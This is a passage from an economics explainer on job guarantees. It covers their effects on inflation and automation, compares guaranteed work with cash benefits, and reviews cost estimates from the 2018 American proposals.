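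A fixed wage could restrain inflation in several ways. Public spending on guaranteed jobs falls automatically in a boom, when people leave for private jobs. The government also avoids bidding against private firms for scarce workers. A guarantee hires from the back of the hiring queue that the 1966 commission described, whereas ordinary stimulus first raises demand for workers at the front. Private employers who face high wage demands can recruit people from guaranteed jobs by paying slightly more than the guaranteed wage.

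Mitchell (1998) argues in *The Buffer Stock Employment Model and the NAIRU* that pay rises quickly in casual, low-wage jobs during an ordinary boom, and that workers with secure contracts then demand raises to restore their pay advantage, which pushes up prices. Under a guarantee, the government fixes pay at the bottom, so this sequence doesn't start there. Introducing a generous guarantee could still set it off. In the town of 100 workers, a supervisor on $16 would go from earning $6 more than the staff to earning $1 more.

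Wray answered that such an adjustment happens once. Some prices would jump when the programme began, but inflation means a continuing rise. *Randy Wray's Argument That a Job Guarantee Will Suppress Wages* (People's Policy Project, 2018) highlights his reason for expecting wage demands to settle down, which is that workers have more to lose as their wages rise above the guaranteed rate. If a $15-an-hour job is always open, a worker earning $16 risks only $1 an hour by provoking the employer, while a worker earning $40 risks $25.

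This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the promise that a guarantee will give workers more power. MMTUK's *A Counter-Inflationary Job Guarantee for the United Kingdom* (2026) promises genuine bargaining power without a wage-price spiral, at a guaranteed wage of £15 an hour. Both are possible if workers earning near that wage win a single large rise and everyone else gains little. But a programme that gave all workers the confidence to ask for more every year could not be relied on to hold prices steady.

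The buffer-stock economists did not think the pool would control inflation by itself. Conventional economists believe that inflation accelerates when unemployment falls below a certain level, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment (NAIRU). Mitchell replaced it with the NAIBER, the share of all workers who must be in guaranteed jobs for inflation to stay steady. He accepted that a shrinking pool would have less influence over private wages. If inflation rose, the government would have to raise taxes or interest rates, or cut other spending, until enough people had moved from private jobs into the pool. The advantage over present policy is that people who lost private jobs would move into guaranteed work rather than unemployment.

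### The dispute over inflation

The British economist Malcolm Sawyer doubted that the guarantee would make prices steadier. In *Employer of last resort* (2003), he argued that it would weaken one of the main restraints on wage demands, the cost of losing a job. That cost depends on how much income a worker loses and for how long. For example, a warehouse worker who earns $20 an hour and would receive benefits worth $8 an hour stands to lose $12 an hour. A guaranteed job at $15 would reduce that loss to $5. If the worker would otherwise expect to be out of work for 10 weeks, dismissal would cost as much as before only if they expected to spend 24 weeks in the guaranteed job. For stays to average that long, the pool of workers in guaranteed jobs would have to be much larger.

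On this view, a job guarantee would have to employ more people than would otherwise be unemployed. The blog post *Mainly for economists* (2017) reaches the same result but points out that total output need not fall, because people in guaranteed jobs produce something and unemployed people don't. Any loss would depend on how the value of the guaranteed work compared with that of the private jobs lost.

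Sawyer also questioned whether the fixed wage was a new kind of anchor for prices. Unemployment benefits already set a floor under wages, and a government could just as well hold benefits or the minimum wage constant. He concluded that a guarantee would be at least as inflationary as existing policy, though perhaps no more so.

Mitchell and Wray's *In Defense of Employer of Last Resort* (2005) replied that Sawyer had treated the guarantee as an ordinary stimulus. In their design, the government could cut other spending or raise taxes when the programme began and still employ everyone who applied. They also thought that people in guaranteed jobs would restrain private wages better than unemployed people do. Someone who has recently been working reliably is easier to hire, so an employer can more credibly refuse a pay demand. Sawyer's larger pool would then be unnecessary, and the economy could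 sustain more private employment without rising inflation.

A job guarantee would make workers less afraid of losing their jobs, which raises wage demands, but it would also make replacements easier to find, which lowers them. Neither side measured these effects, so it is unclear from their exchange which is larger. The balance probably differs between occupations. Guarantee workers, who would have recent work experience, might hold down the pay of cleaners or warehouse staff, but they would have little effect on electricians' pay unless some of them were electricians.

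Palley (2019), in *What's Wrong With Modern Money Theory (MMT)*, assumed that the government would raise the guaranteed wage with prices to protect its buying power. An initial burst of inflation would raise the guaranteed wage, private employers would have to raise pay too, and their higher costs would push prices up again. If they did not raise pay, workers would move to public jobs and private output would fall. Palley feared that a policy meant to stabilise the economy could become an "automatic destabilizer". He thought an indexed minimum wage was less dangerous because it does not come with the offer of a job.

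Mitchell and Wray conceded that a job guarantee with an indexed wage could worsen inflation if the benefits it replaced had not been indexed, but said they were not proposing an indexed wage. After ten years of 3% inflation, though, a wage fixed at $15 would buy only what about $11 buys today. Wray expected pressure to raise the wage, and in a passage that Sawyer quotes, he described such rises as recognising past inflation rather than causing more. Every few years, the government would therefore have to choose between keeping the wage fixed, which anchors prices better, and raising it to protect the living standards of the people who depend on it. Letting the wage lose real value would be hard to reconcile with Tcherneva's 2026 redesign, which makes the guarantee a standard for decent work.

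### A pool that does not shrink

The theory was designed for an economy in which private demand for workers falls in recessions and then recovers. Suppose the government in the town of 100 workers sets the guaranteed wage at $10, the old market rate. The pool is empty until private demand drops to L = 110 − 2w, when 10 people join it. They return to private jobs in the recovery if a recession caused the drop, but stay in the pool if automation caused it. Officials would see 10 people join in either case and might take years to learn the cause.

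Crop buffer stocks have failed in this way. Sawyer pointed out that the government has to choose a price that roughly balances supply and demand over the whole cycle, or its stores will keep filling up. In the example, the balancing wage after automation is $5. The government could empty the pool by cutting the guaranteed wage to $5, but few supporters would consider this a success.

The government could try to create more private jobs by spending more or cutting taxes. This would work as long as firms wanted to hire from the guarantee's pool of workers. Mosler acknowledged that if the people left in the pool have no value to private employers, further stimulus may not shrink it and may only reduce the value of the currency. Firms would compete for workers who already had jobs, which would raise prices without shrinking the pool. He recommended a well-organised programme of education and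 training within the guarantee. This would help if people in the pool lacked skills, but much less if machines could also do the jobs they were training for.

A large pool of workers in guaranteed jobs would at least make inflation easier to control. Mitchell worried mainly that a boom could empty the pool and end its influence over wages, whereas lasting automation would enlarge it. He did expect a large pool to slow productivity growth, because people would have moved out of more productive private work. With automation, productivity in private firms could be rising quickly at the same time, but under Mosler's plan people in the pool would not automatically share in the gains. Mosler expected rising productivity to leave private wages unchanged wherever someone from the pool could do the job equally well, and the guaranteed wage would rise only if the government raised it.

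In their reply to Sawyer, Mitchell and Wray divided the pool of workers in guaranteed jobs into a stable core and a smaller group that would come and go with the business cycle. They suggested that a pool of 8 million might vary by about 2 million. The core would consist of people whose skills no longer matched what employers wanted. Lasting job losses from automation would enlarge this core, and they proposed giving these workers continuing work, such as shopping and gardening for frail older people.

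They offered professional workers less. They accepted that highly skilled people in guaranteed jobs would be underemployed, but expected most laid-off professionals to live on severance pay while they looked for something better. That is reasonable when a firm fails and its competitors are still hiring. But an accountant whose whole occupation had shrunk could run out of severance pay before finding work, and a graduate who had never had a job would have none.

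### Would the floor speed up automation?

A higher wage floor makes it more profitable to replace workers with machines. If a machine that does one person's work costs $12 an hour to own and run, an employer paying $10 keeps the worker and an employer paying $15 buys the machine. This could explain part of the fall from 100 private jobs to 90 in the example. The effect could grow over time, because more customers for such machines would encourage manufacturers to develop cheaper ones. Demand for workers would then fall at every wage, and the guarantee would have helped cause the job losses it was meant to relieve. India's rural job guarantee has let economists look for this effect in farm wages and machinery.

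Faster automation is harmful when the replaced worker's next job produces less than the machine costs. The machine costs society $12 an hour. If the worker produces $18 an hour in the guaranteed job, after materials and supervision, society gains $6 an hour because the higher wage has moved the worker to more valuable work. If the worker produces only $6 an hour there, society loses $6 an hour. Make-work therefore does more damage where employers can easily automate.

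The effect would fall mainly on low-paid jobs, whereas the office jobs that disappeared in America between 2023 and 2026 were mostly better paid. A clerk on $60,000 a year earns nearly $30 an hour, and an employer who can replace the clerk with $10,000 of software will do so whether or not a job guarantee offers $15 an hour. A $15 floor matters more to a supermarket choosing between cashiers and self-service tills. The $25 floor in Pressley's resolution would affect many more employers, including some that now find people cheaper than software.

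Supporters of the guarantee want private employers to face this pressure. Tcherneva gives the example of an Uber driver who could instead provide community transport with regular hours, full benefits and a living wage. Ride-hailing and delivery companies would then have to improve their terms to keep their drivers. She compares the guarantee to public schools and libraries, which give everyone an alternative to what private companies offer.

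This answer is strongest where employers have power over wages, as in the care home that could pay $15 and still make a profit. It is weaker where a firm makes little profit, because its customers would have to pay more or go without. It also doesn't remove the incentive to automate, since a ride-hailing company that had to match a good public job would have more reason to invest in driverless cars. Tcherneva could reply that the former drivers would then be free to do work that communities need more.

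Her plan also avoids the problem of a pool that doesn't shrink, because the permanent services she wants would need their staff in good times too. For the same reason, private firms could hire those workers less easily in a boom, and the buffer-stock economists were relying on such hiring to restrain wages.

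## Theory: giving people a job rather than cash

Economists generally start from the view that cash is the best way to help someone. Suppose a guaranteed job costs the government $21 an hour, $15 for the wage and $6 for materials and supervision. If the government gave the worker the $21 instead, she could spend the hour studying, looking after her children or applying for better jobs. She knows which of these she needs most, and officials don't. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, give the general rule that nobody prefers in-kind support to cash that costs the government the same.

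The rule assumes that people can buy whatever they would have received in kind. That is reasonable for food, but colleagues, regular hours and a task that other people depend on are hard to buy, especially in a town where firms have stopped hiring. A guaranteed job may therefore be worth more to her than the $21, but only if she wants these things.

This reasoning supports an offer of work but not a requirement to work. If people already choose what is best for them, a requirement can only take options away. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, describes the common mistake of concluding that work requirements are good for people because they increase employment, which is good for people. A voluntary job adds an option, so the person offered it cannot lose by it. Taxpayers still have to ask whether their money would do more good as cash.

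### Self-targeting

A government rarely knows who needs help, since some claimants hide savings or jobs. Offering modestly paid work partly solves this problem, because only people with no better option accept it. Economists call this self-targeting.

Suppose 200 people in a town report no income, and the government has $6,000 a day to help them. Half of them really have none. The others earn $12 an hour in jobs they hide from the tax office. If the government hands out cash, all 200 claim it and get $30 each. If it instead offers $60 for six hours of daytime work, the hidden earners stay away, since they would give up $72 to earn $60. The other 100 accept. If they value their free time at $2 an hour, each ends up $48 better off, compared with $30 from the cash, even if the work is useless.

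Supervision can easily use up this gain. If it costs $18 a day per worker, the government can pay each worker only $42, and each is $30 better off, the same as with cash. The work would then have to produce something to justify the programme.

Nichols and Zeckhauser use the word "ordeal" for a burden that people must accept to qualify for help. If a benefit is worth 100 units of welfare to a needy person and 10 to someone else, an ordeal that reduces welfare by 11 units will deter only the person who doesn't need the benefit. They suggest that menial work at low pay could have this effect, partly because it leaves no time for a concealed job.

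Nichols and Zeckhauser's own calculations suggest that the gains from sorting are modest. In a model with one high earner and one low earner, a cash transfer raises the pair's combined welfare from 7.131 to 7.237. The high earner might work less to pass as poor and collect the transfer. A cap on recipients' earnings makes this less attractive, so the government can afford a larger transfer, and combined welfare rises to 7.248. The cap adds only about a tenth as much as the transfer did, and they warn that two-person examples probably overstate the benefit.

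Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argue in *Workfare versus Welfare* (1992) that a work requirement screens out people who don't need support and gives people a reason to acquire skills that keep them out of poverty. The second effect is less useful when automation causes the poverty. A translator who trained for years already had skills and could hardly have foreseen which ones software would replace.

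Governments can also pay cash to people with visible traits that go with low earnings, such as a disability, which economists call tagging. Healthcare Economist (2006), a blog that summarises Besley and Coate's model, notes that tagging does not distort the incentive to work but is imperfect and adds administrative costs. Layoffs appear in payroll records, so a government could find many displaced workers without requiring them to work, but it would miss graduates whom firms had never hired.

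Self-targeting conflicts with much of what supporters want from a job guarantee, because it works best when the pay is low and the work is dull. At the $25 an hour in Pressley's resolution, six hours would pay $150, and people with hidden earnings would apply too. Self-targeting also turns away some people in need. A woman who would have to pay someone $70 a day to take over the care of her father gains nothing from a job that pays $60.

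### Benefits that cash may not provide

Currie and Gahvari, in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, trace the traditional case for in-kind support to paternalism, one form of which arises because other people care how the poor live. A taxpayer may gladly pay a neighbour to help in a nursery but resent paying the same neighbour to stay at home. Roosevelt judged that voters would support relief for longer if recipients worked. Counting taxpayers' satisfaction as a benefit is awkward, because it would also credit a programme with the pleasure some of them get from seeing others work for their income.

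Work can also benefit people who neither do it nor pay for it. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs give social connections and political stability as examples. Friendships at work depend on several people turning up, so when one person leaves, the others lose out too. Work can also harm other people, by crowding the roads or by adding to a competition in which people gain status at others' expense.

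Workers may also misjudge what a job does for them, which Korinek and Juelfs call an internality. Someone who spends their days alone and without a routine might turn down a job that would make them happier. People can also make the opposite mistake, believing that work is essential to their happiness when they would be happier with more time for their family.

Kasy and Lehner use an older term, "latent benefits", for the contact, status, structure and purpose that come with a job. Cash gives people security and more control over their lives, but it does not by itself provide these benefits. They conclude that a government should offer both a basic income as a floor for everyone and a job guarantee for people who lack contact, routine and recognition, above all the long-term unemployed. They rely partly on experiments in Austria and Germany that they helped to evaluate.

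A basic income would also strengthen workers' bargaining position, as Tcherneva expects a job guarantee to do. Tax credits for people in work weaken it, since a worker who quits loses the credit along with the wage. Some supporters of a job guarantee fear that a basic income would let employers cut pay. Kasy and Lehner think this unlikely, because a basic income makes it easier to live without a job and, if anything, reduces the number of people looking for one.

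Their plan for combining the policies has a weakness. They argue that universal benefits carry no stigma because receiving one reveals nothing about a person. A job guarantee mainly for the long-term unemployed would lack that advantage, since everyone would know why its workers were there.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, prefer a job guarantee because they fear that a basic income would create a "meaning vacuum". They compared job satisfaction and exposure to automation across 417 occupations. The jobs most at risk tended to be unsatisfying according to exposure estimates from 2013, but this pattern weakened or even reversed with estimates from 2023, which put teachers and therapists among those at risk. People who lose their jobs may therefore lose meaning as well as pay, but a therapist would not necessarily find the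 same meaning in a guaranteed job. O'Neill and colleagues also observe that retired people find an identity in community, care and learning, which suggests that paid work is not the only source of meaning.

### A test for make-work

These arguments fit into a single test. Compare an hour of guaranteed work at $15 with a gift of $15, and measure the following in dollars:

- *y* is the value of the output, at the lowest price for which the public could have got it another way.
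- *v* is what the working is worth to the worker, apart from the wage.
- *e* is the benefit to other people, apart from the output.
- *m* is the cost of materials and supervision.
- *c* is the value of the worker's time in its next best use.

Taxpayers hand over $15 and the recipient gets $15 in both cases, so the wage cancels out. The job does more good than the cash if

*y* + *v* + *e* > *m* + *c*

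and is make-work if the left side is smaller.

Suppose a town hires people to type up old planning records. In an hour, one worker types records that a contractor would charge $8 for, uses $6 of equipment and supervision, and gives up time worth $5. The output is worth $3 less than the costs, so the job beats cash only if *v* and *e* together exceed $3. If the contractor then starts using AI and charges $2 for the same records, the worker's output is also worth only $2, and *v* and *e* together must exceed $9, even though the worker is as fast as before.

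The contractor's price is an upper limit on *y*. If the town would not have paid even $2 for the records, they are worth less than $2. The limit applies only if users accept the alternative as equally good. A chatbot that costs $2 an hour does not reduce the value of a carer's visit to $2 if the patient wants a person. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs". They expect these jobs to last only where customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when machines do as well or better, and have the income to pay for human work. A guarantee removes the third condition, because the government pays.

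Automation can lower *c* as well. In the town of 100 workers, it reduced what people in the public pool could have produced in private jobs, so their public work didn't have to produce as much to be worthwhile. If the typist's next best option is a private job that now pays $1 an hour instead of $5, *v* and *e* need to exceed only $5. But if she would otherwise have spent the time with her children, AI has not lowered *c*, because it has not made that time less valuable.

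Taxes add another cost because people and firms change what they do to avoid paying them. Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents. The wage still cancels out, since the government would have to raise the same $15 for the gift. Materials and supervision now cost $7.50 rather than $6, so *v* and *e* must exceed $4.50 before AI arrives and $10.50 afterwards. If the work replaces something the government would have bought anyway, the contractor loses the business, but the test becomes easier to pass because each dollar the government saves also avoids 25 cents of tax costs.

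The cost of taxation also makes self-targeting more valuable. In the earlier example, the cash scheme paid $3,000 a day to people with hidden jobs, and raising that money would cost the economy another $750. Cash payments also reduce tax revenue if recipients work less. Kasy and Lehner put this loss at about 7.5% of the payments in the German basic income trial.

### When a planner would phase out work

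Korinek and Juelfs asked how a society should divide work and income as machines improve. They imagined a planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing, knows how productive everyone is, and can assign both hours and income. In their basic model, people value free time and any consumption beyond what they need to survive, and each extra hour or dollar matters less than the last. People have the same tastes but differ in how productive they are.

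The planner gives everyone the same income, because an extra dollar does the most good for whoever has least, but assigns them different hours. An hour of work is worthwhile only if its output matters more than the free time it uses up, and free time is worth as much to a slow worker as to a fast one. Less productive people therefore work fewer hours and are the first to stop. Korinek and Juelfs say these workers have a "comparative advantage in enjoying leisure".

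For example, suppose three people could produce $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 a year if they worked every available hour, and each needs $10,000 to survive. Let a person's wellbeing be ln(income − $10,000) + ln(share of time that is free). With this formula, people should work only if their full-time output is more than the amount by which everyone's income exceeds $10,000. The table shows how much of the available time each would work as machines produce more.

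| Output of machines | Person who could produce $60,000 | Person who could produce $40,000 | Person who could produce $20,000 | Income of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 75% | 62.5% | 25% | $25,000 |
| $30,000 | 67% | 50% | 0% | $30,000 |
| $130,000 | 33% | 0% | 0% | $50,000 |
| $210,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | $70,000 |

The least productive person stops working when machines produce $30,000, though they are as capable as before. Everyone is richer by then, so the little this person could add matters less than the free time. Once machines produce more than enough for everyone to survive, people also stop working sooner if automation lowers what they can produce. A job guarantee would do nearly the opposite, since it would give jobs to the people employers least want to hire.

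Korinek and Juelfs accept that no government could carry out this plan. Everyone gets the same income, so those who work the longest end up worst off. A person who could produce $60,000 would do better by pretending they could produce only $20,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed work requirements to deal with this temptation, so a model that leaves out the temptation cannot show that a real government should do without work requirements.

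The results change if people enjoy the work itself. When someone's first hour of work brings more satisfaction than the free time it replaces, the planner never phases out that person's work, even if it produces nothing. In the make-work test, this means *v* is greater than *c*. But the model leaves out materials and supervision. In the records office after AI, where *y* is $2 and *m* is $6, *v* would have to exceed *c* by $4 for the job to pass the test, unless other people benefited too.

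Enjoyment also doesn't justify a subsidy if workers are aware of it, because they will accept lower pay for work they like. Before AI, the town could pay a typist $2 an hour and break even, since an hour's records were worth $8 and the other costs were $6. Someone with a basic income who valued the work at $4 an hour and their time at $5 would accept. A minimum wage would rule this job out, and the person would not do it unpaid, because they value their time $1 an hour more than the work. After AI, the typist would have to pay the town $4 an hour for the town to break even, and would rather stay at home.

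In the model, the right subsidy covers only the benefits of work that workers don't take into account. For each hour of work, it equals the benefit to others plus the amount by which the worker underestimates the work's value to them. If an hour of work benefits others by $2 and is worth $5 to a worker who thinks it is worth $3, the subsidy should be $4. If work harms others, or workers overestimate its value to themselves, the right policy can be a tax.

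Korinek and Juelfs doubt that a government could use this formula well. People disagree about which benefits of work are real, and society might find better ways than paid work to provide them. Unemployment makes people of working age miserable, whereas retirement on average makes people happier, so some of the harm may come from how others regard a person without a job. Korinek and Juelfs recommend government benefits that don't require work, including a basic income that starts small and grows with the income from capital and machines.

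Most retired people, however, expected to stop work and have friends who have stopped too. A 40-year-old whose occupation has disappeared has neither advantage. Korinek and Juelfs think it may take a new generation to become fully comfortable with life without work. They allow that governments might support jobs in the meantime for those who want them, which is a case for a voluntary, temporary job guarantee.

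### The dispute over "basic jobs"

In 2018, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a more practical case against job guarantees in *Basic Income, Not Basic Jobs*, published on Slate Star Codex. He was answering an essay by Simon Sarris, who thought guaranteed work might do more than a basic income to give people purpose and community.

Alexander began with people who cannot easily take a job. Officials would have to decide who was too disabled to work, and he had seen patients wait months or years for such decisions. People who look after sick relatives or young children would have to leave them with someone else. Working also costs money, and many of his poorer patients had trouble paying for the car that got them to work. A basic income would go to all of these people without anyone judging their reasons for staying at home.

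Sarris replied, in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Basic Jobs*, that he wanted to add an option to existing welfare and never expected it to suit everyone. This answers much of Alexander's objection, because a disabled person who keeps her benefit loses nothing when her neighbour gets a job. The objection remains strong against a guarantee that replaces benefits, and it has some force when money is short, because a government that spends its budget on jobs has less to give carers.

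A social policy researcher from Scandinavia, where claimants who can work have to do so, defended official assessments of people's ability to work. Through these assessments, officials discovered that many long-term claimants were disabled and moved them to a more generous pension. The researcher added that a basic income would not end such assessments, because people with severe disabilities need more than everyone else gets.

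Alexander also objected that a guarantee has to keep bad workers. Suppose a good worker produces one unit of value in a job, but one worker in ten causes ten units of damage. Ten hires then produce nine units and destroy ten, so a private firm would leave the jobs empty however low the wage. A firm can also dismiss workers who cause serious damage, but a programme that does so no longer guarantees a job. In the make-work test, *y* is an average over everyone who applies, so it could be negative.

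Workers could also get stuck in bad jobs. People with a bad boss in the private sector can look for another employer, but someone who can get only a guaranteed job may have no alternative. Alexander expected that governments under pressure to save money would let conditions deteriorate, much as he thought Amazon had in its warehouses. A reader replied that competition drives Amazon to push its staff, and that guaranteed jobs would more likely involve too little to do. Alexander called this a good point. Boredom is less harmful than exhaustion, but having too little to do suggests that the work would often be make-work.

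Another reader persuaded Alexander that he could not treat cost as an equal problem for a job guarantee and a basic income, as he had hoped to. Almost everyone would take a basic income, the reader argued, but only people without a better option would take an unattractive public job. This argument supports only low-paid guarantees, the kind Alexander most disliked.

The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib, found Alexander's arguments against a job guarantee very persuasive but preferred wage subsidies to a basic income. In his example, the government abolishes the minimum wage, entry-level jobs pay $9 an hour, and the government adds $6. More people then look for work, so the wage employers pay falls to $8 and workers take home $14. Firms compete for staff, and anyone with a bad boss can leave for a better one. Sumner also reminded Alexander that work, however unpleasant, produces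 the things people consume. He thought a basic income might make sense once robots did most of the work.

Alexander and Sumner both assumed that private employers would still want people. Alexander expected that a basic income would make it easier for those who wanted work to find it, because others would quit and employers would have to replace them. If machines filled the vacancies instead, people with a basic income could have no chance of a job, and a wage subsidy would do little unless it made people cheaper than the machines. A public job might then be the only kind available. But the machines would also have reduced the value of much of the work a government could offer, so the programme would depend more on care and other work that people want a person to do.

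Combining a job guarantee with a basic income might solve Alexander's problem of the bad worker. In *Basic Income and a Public Job Offer*, FitzRoy and Jin (2017) argue that a job guarantee without penalties would encourage people to shirk, while one with penalties would leave dismissed workers with no income. They propose giving most British adults a modest basic income and offering a public job, paid below the minimum wage, to anyone who meets basic standards of attendance and performance.

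In FitzRoy and Jin's example, the basic income is £6,000 a year and a full-time public job pays £12,000. After tax at one third, a single person receiving both has £12,000, which is above the poverty line of £10,080. A private job at the minimum wage would leave the same person with about £14,650, so there is still a reason to look for one. Someone who lost the public job, or could not take it because of a sick parent, would have £4,000 after tax, less than half the poverty line, though disability and housing benefits would continue for those who qualified. FitzRoy and Jin calculate that two million full-time workers would cost £16 billion a year in wages after tax, plus administration, but they say the biggest unknown in their proposal is how many people would accept a job.

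## Budget estimates: the cost per worker

The wage makes up roughly 60% to 70% of the cost of a guaranteed job. The rest pays for payroll tax, health cover, tools, supervisors and the office that hires people.

One example is a full-time home-care job at $17 an hour. According to Common Dreams' *Tariffs Won't Help US Workers. A Job Guarantee Would*, 39 million American workers earn less than that.

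| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $35,360 | $17 for 2,080 hours |
| Employer's payroll tax | $2,705 | 7.65% of the wage |
| Health cover and other benefits | $12,000 | Assumed |
| Materials and travel | $4,000 | Assumed |
| Supervision | $4,000 | One supervisor, costing $80,000, for every 20 workers |
| Administration | $2,000 | Assumed |
| Gross cost | $60,065 | |

Other kinds of work would cost more. A path-repair crew could easily need $11,000 of supplies per worker, which would raise the cost of each job to about $67,000. At the $25 wage in Pressley's resolution, the home-care job would cost about $78,000.

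### From gross to net

The government recovers part of this money. The employer's payroll tax, for example, is a cost to the programme but income to the Treasury. How much more the government recovers depends on who takes the job.

The Hamilton Project (2019), an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, estimated that a single person earning $30,000 would owe about $6,000 in payroll and federal income tax. If the same earner headed a household of four, tax credits would reduce that to zero. Unemployment benefits were worth about $300 a week, but only about a quarter of unemployed people received them. Giving a recipient a job saves the government this money only until the benefits would have run out.

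The next table applies these findings to the $60,000 job. It assumes that a single worker pays a fifth of the wage in tax and would otherwise have claimed unemployment benefits for six months. The savings on food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, are also assumptions.

| | Single person on unemployment benefit | Parent in a family of four, not on unemployment benefit | Shop assistant leaving a $15 job |
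|---|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Unemployment benefit saved | $7,800 | $0 | $0 |
| Food aid saved | $2,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Medicaid saved | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Extra tax recovered | $7,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Net cost | $37,200 | $49,000 | $59,000 |

In the second year the single person's net cost rises to $45,000, because the unemployment benefit would have run out. The shop assistant costs almost the full amount from the start, since she was already paying tax and received little from the government. If the shop replaces her with someone who was unemployed, the government saves on that person instead, but if the shop installs a self-service till, the government saves nothing.

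The net cost per worker should fall in a recession, when more applicants come straight from unemployment benefit, and rise in a boom. The total cost still grows in a recession because many more people apply.

### The American costings of 2018

Two teams of economists estimated the cost of a national job guarantee in 2018, when unemployment was about 4.1%, close to its level in late 2026. Paul, Darity and Hamilton wrote *The Federal Job Guarantee* (2018) for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute concerned with poverty. Wray, Dantas and colleagues, including Tcherneva, worked with the Levy Economics Institute on *Public Service Employment* (2018).

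| | Paul and colleagues | Wray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | From $11.83 an hour, averaging $32,500 a year | $15 an hour for everyone |
| Payroll tax and benefits, full-time | $12,500 | $6,240 |
| Materials and supplies, full-time | $11,000 | $7,800 |
| Cost of a full-time job | $56,000 | About $45,000 |
| People employed | 10.7 million | 11.6 to 15.4 million at the peak |
| Gross cost per year | $543 billion | $409 to $543 billion |
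| Macroeconomic model | None | Fair model |
| Extra private jobs | No estimate of their own | 3.3 to 4.2 million at the peak |

Both teams arrived at $543 billion by coincidence. Paul and colleagues multiplied $56,000 per full-time job by 9.7 million, the number of such jobs needed to give 10.7 million people the hours they wanted. Wray and colleagues' larger scenario had about 15 million people working an average of 32 hours a week, so each person cost only about $36,000.

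Benefits account for more than half of the $11,000 difference in the cost of a full-time job. Wray and colleagues allowed 20% of the wage, or $6,240, for health insurance, childcare and the employer's payroll tax. The tax would take nearly $2,400 of that, leaving less than $4,000 for health insurance and childcare. They hoped to provide health cover by expanding Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Paul and colleagues allowed $10,000 for benefits, based on the premiums for federal employees in 2017. Their figure is probably closer to what the job guarantee bills of 2026 would require.

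Both figures may still be too low. Dolan (2019), in *The Economics of a Job Guarantee*, noted that neither included administrative support or casework with people who are hard to employ. A guarantee cannot turn those people away, so it would need more casework than an ordinary employer does.

Paul and colleagues started with 13.1 million people who were unemployed, had recently given up looking for work, or worked part time because they could not find full-time jobs. They assumed the guarantee would cut this group from 8.2% of the labour force to 1.5%. They did not estimate how the programme would change the wider economy. They cited an earlier estimate that each public job creates 0.26 private jobs because the workers spend their pay, but warned that the effect is smaller near full employment.

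Wray and colleagues used the Fair model, a set of equations, fitted to past American data, that forecasts output, prices, jobs and the federal budget. In their larger scenario, private employers added as many as 4.2 million jobs, or about 0.27 for each job in the programme. The increase in inflation peaked at 0.74 percentage points in 2020 and had almost disappeared by 2027.

In the model, the federal deficit grew by much less than the gross cost. Before interest on the extra debt, it rose by $354 billion a year in the first five years and $326 billion a year in the next five. With interest, the figures were $378 billion and $415 billion. Wray and colleagues assumed savings of about $19 billion a year on Medicaid and the same on the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low pay, and they considered both figures cautious. Most of the rest of the gap came from taxes, including taxes on the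 growth the model predicted.

That growth depended on two assumptions. First, the government paid for the jobs without raising taxes, so the whole programme acted as a stimulus. An AI tax would take money out of the economy as the wages put it in, leaving less extra growth to tax. Second, the Federal Reserve did not raise interest rates in response. When Wray and colleagues let it react as it had in the past, there were about a million fewer extra private jobs, 600,000 to 900,000 more people in the programme, and a larger deficit. With unemployment at 4.1%, a central bank would probably have raised rates.

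### How many people would leave private jobs

The least certain number in both cost estimates is how many people would quit a job to join a job guarantee. Paul and colleagues included no full-time private workers in their total, while Wray and colleagues included at most 160,000 out of a potential workforce of 12.7 to 17.4 million.

Wray and colleagues reached 160,000 by assuming that a quarter of the 640,000 full-time jobs paying the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour or less would disappear. They expected employers to raise pay for everyone else earning below $15. But the Hamilton Project counted 27.9 million full-time workers who earned less than $15, so Wray and colleagues were assuming that fewer than 1% of them would move into the job guarantee.

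They were right to expect many employers to raise pay. A shop that pays $14.50 would rather pay another 50 cents an hour than lose its staff, and some workers would stay for less because they like the job or hope for promotion. Both teams also pointed to studies in which higher minimum wages eliminated few jobs. Dolan replied that those studies mostly covered small increases, whereas $15 plus benefits was more than double the federal minimum. An employer who paid $9 would have had to raise wages by two-thirds and match the health cover.

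If a quarter of the 27.9 million had moved into the programme, it would have gained 7 million workers and its gross cost would have risen by about $316 billion. The government would have recovered little of this money, because these people already had jobs.

Public employers and charities would also face pressure to raise wages. Dolan doubted that a teaching assistant on $11 an hour would happily work beside a new recruit on $15, and voters might refuse to pay for a raise. The Levy Economics Institute (2018) estimated that state budgets would gain $53 billion a year even after governments raised their own staff to the programme's standard, but this gain also relied on the growth in the model.

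The number of people who might move to a guaranteed job depends heavily on its wage. In the Hamilton Project's figures, 5.2 million full-time workers earned less than $10 an hour, under a fifth of the number who earned less than $15. About 19% of full-time workers in Massachusetts earned less than $15, compared with 40% in Mississippi, so a single national wage would draw a far larger share of workers from private employers in some states than in others.

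Critics have used much higher numbers. In American Action Forum's *The Green New Deal*, a centre-right think tank kept the cost of $56,000 a job and changed only who took one:

- With the assumptions of Paul and colleagues, the programme would have cost $547 billion in 2019.
- Adding people who might return to the labour force raised this to $598 billion.
- Adding every worker who earned less than the programme's minimum pay, $473 a week, raised it to $2.6 trillion.
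- Adding everyone below its average pay, $625 a week, raised it to $3.6 trillion.

The last figure is too high to be a forecast. It implies that about 54 million people would leave their jobs and that no employer would raise pay to keep them. A group that large must include many part-time workers, some of whom have low weekly earnings because they want short hours, yet the calculation gives each of them a $56,000 job. Even so, American Action Forum's exercise shows that the assumption about who would switch affects the total far more than any dispute about health premiums or supplies.

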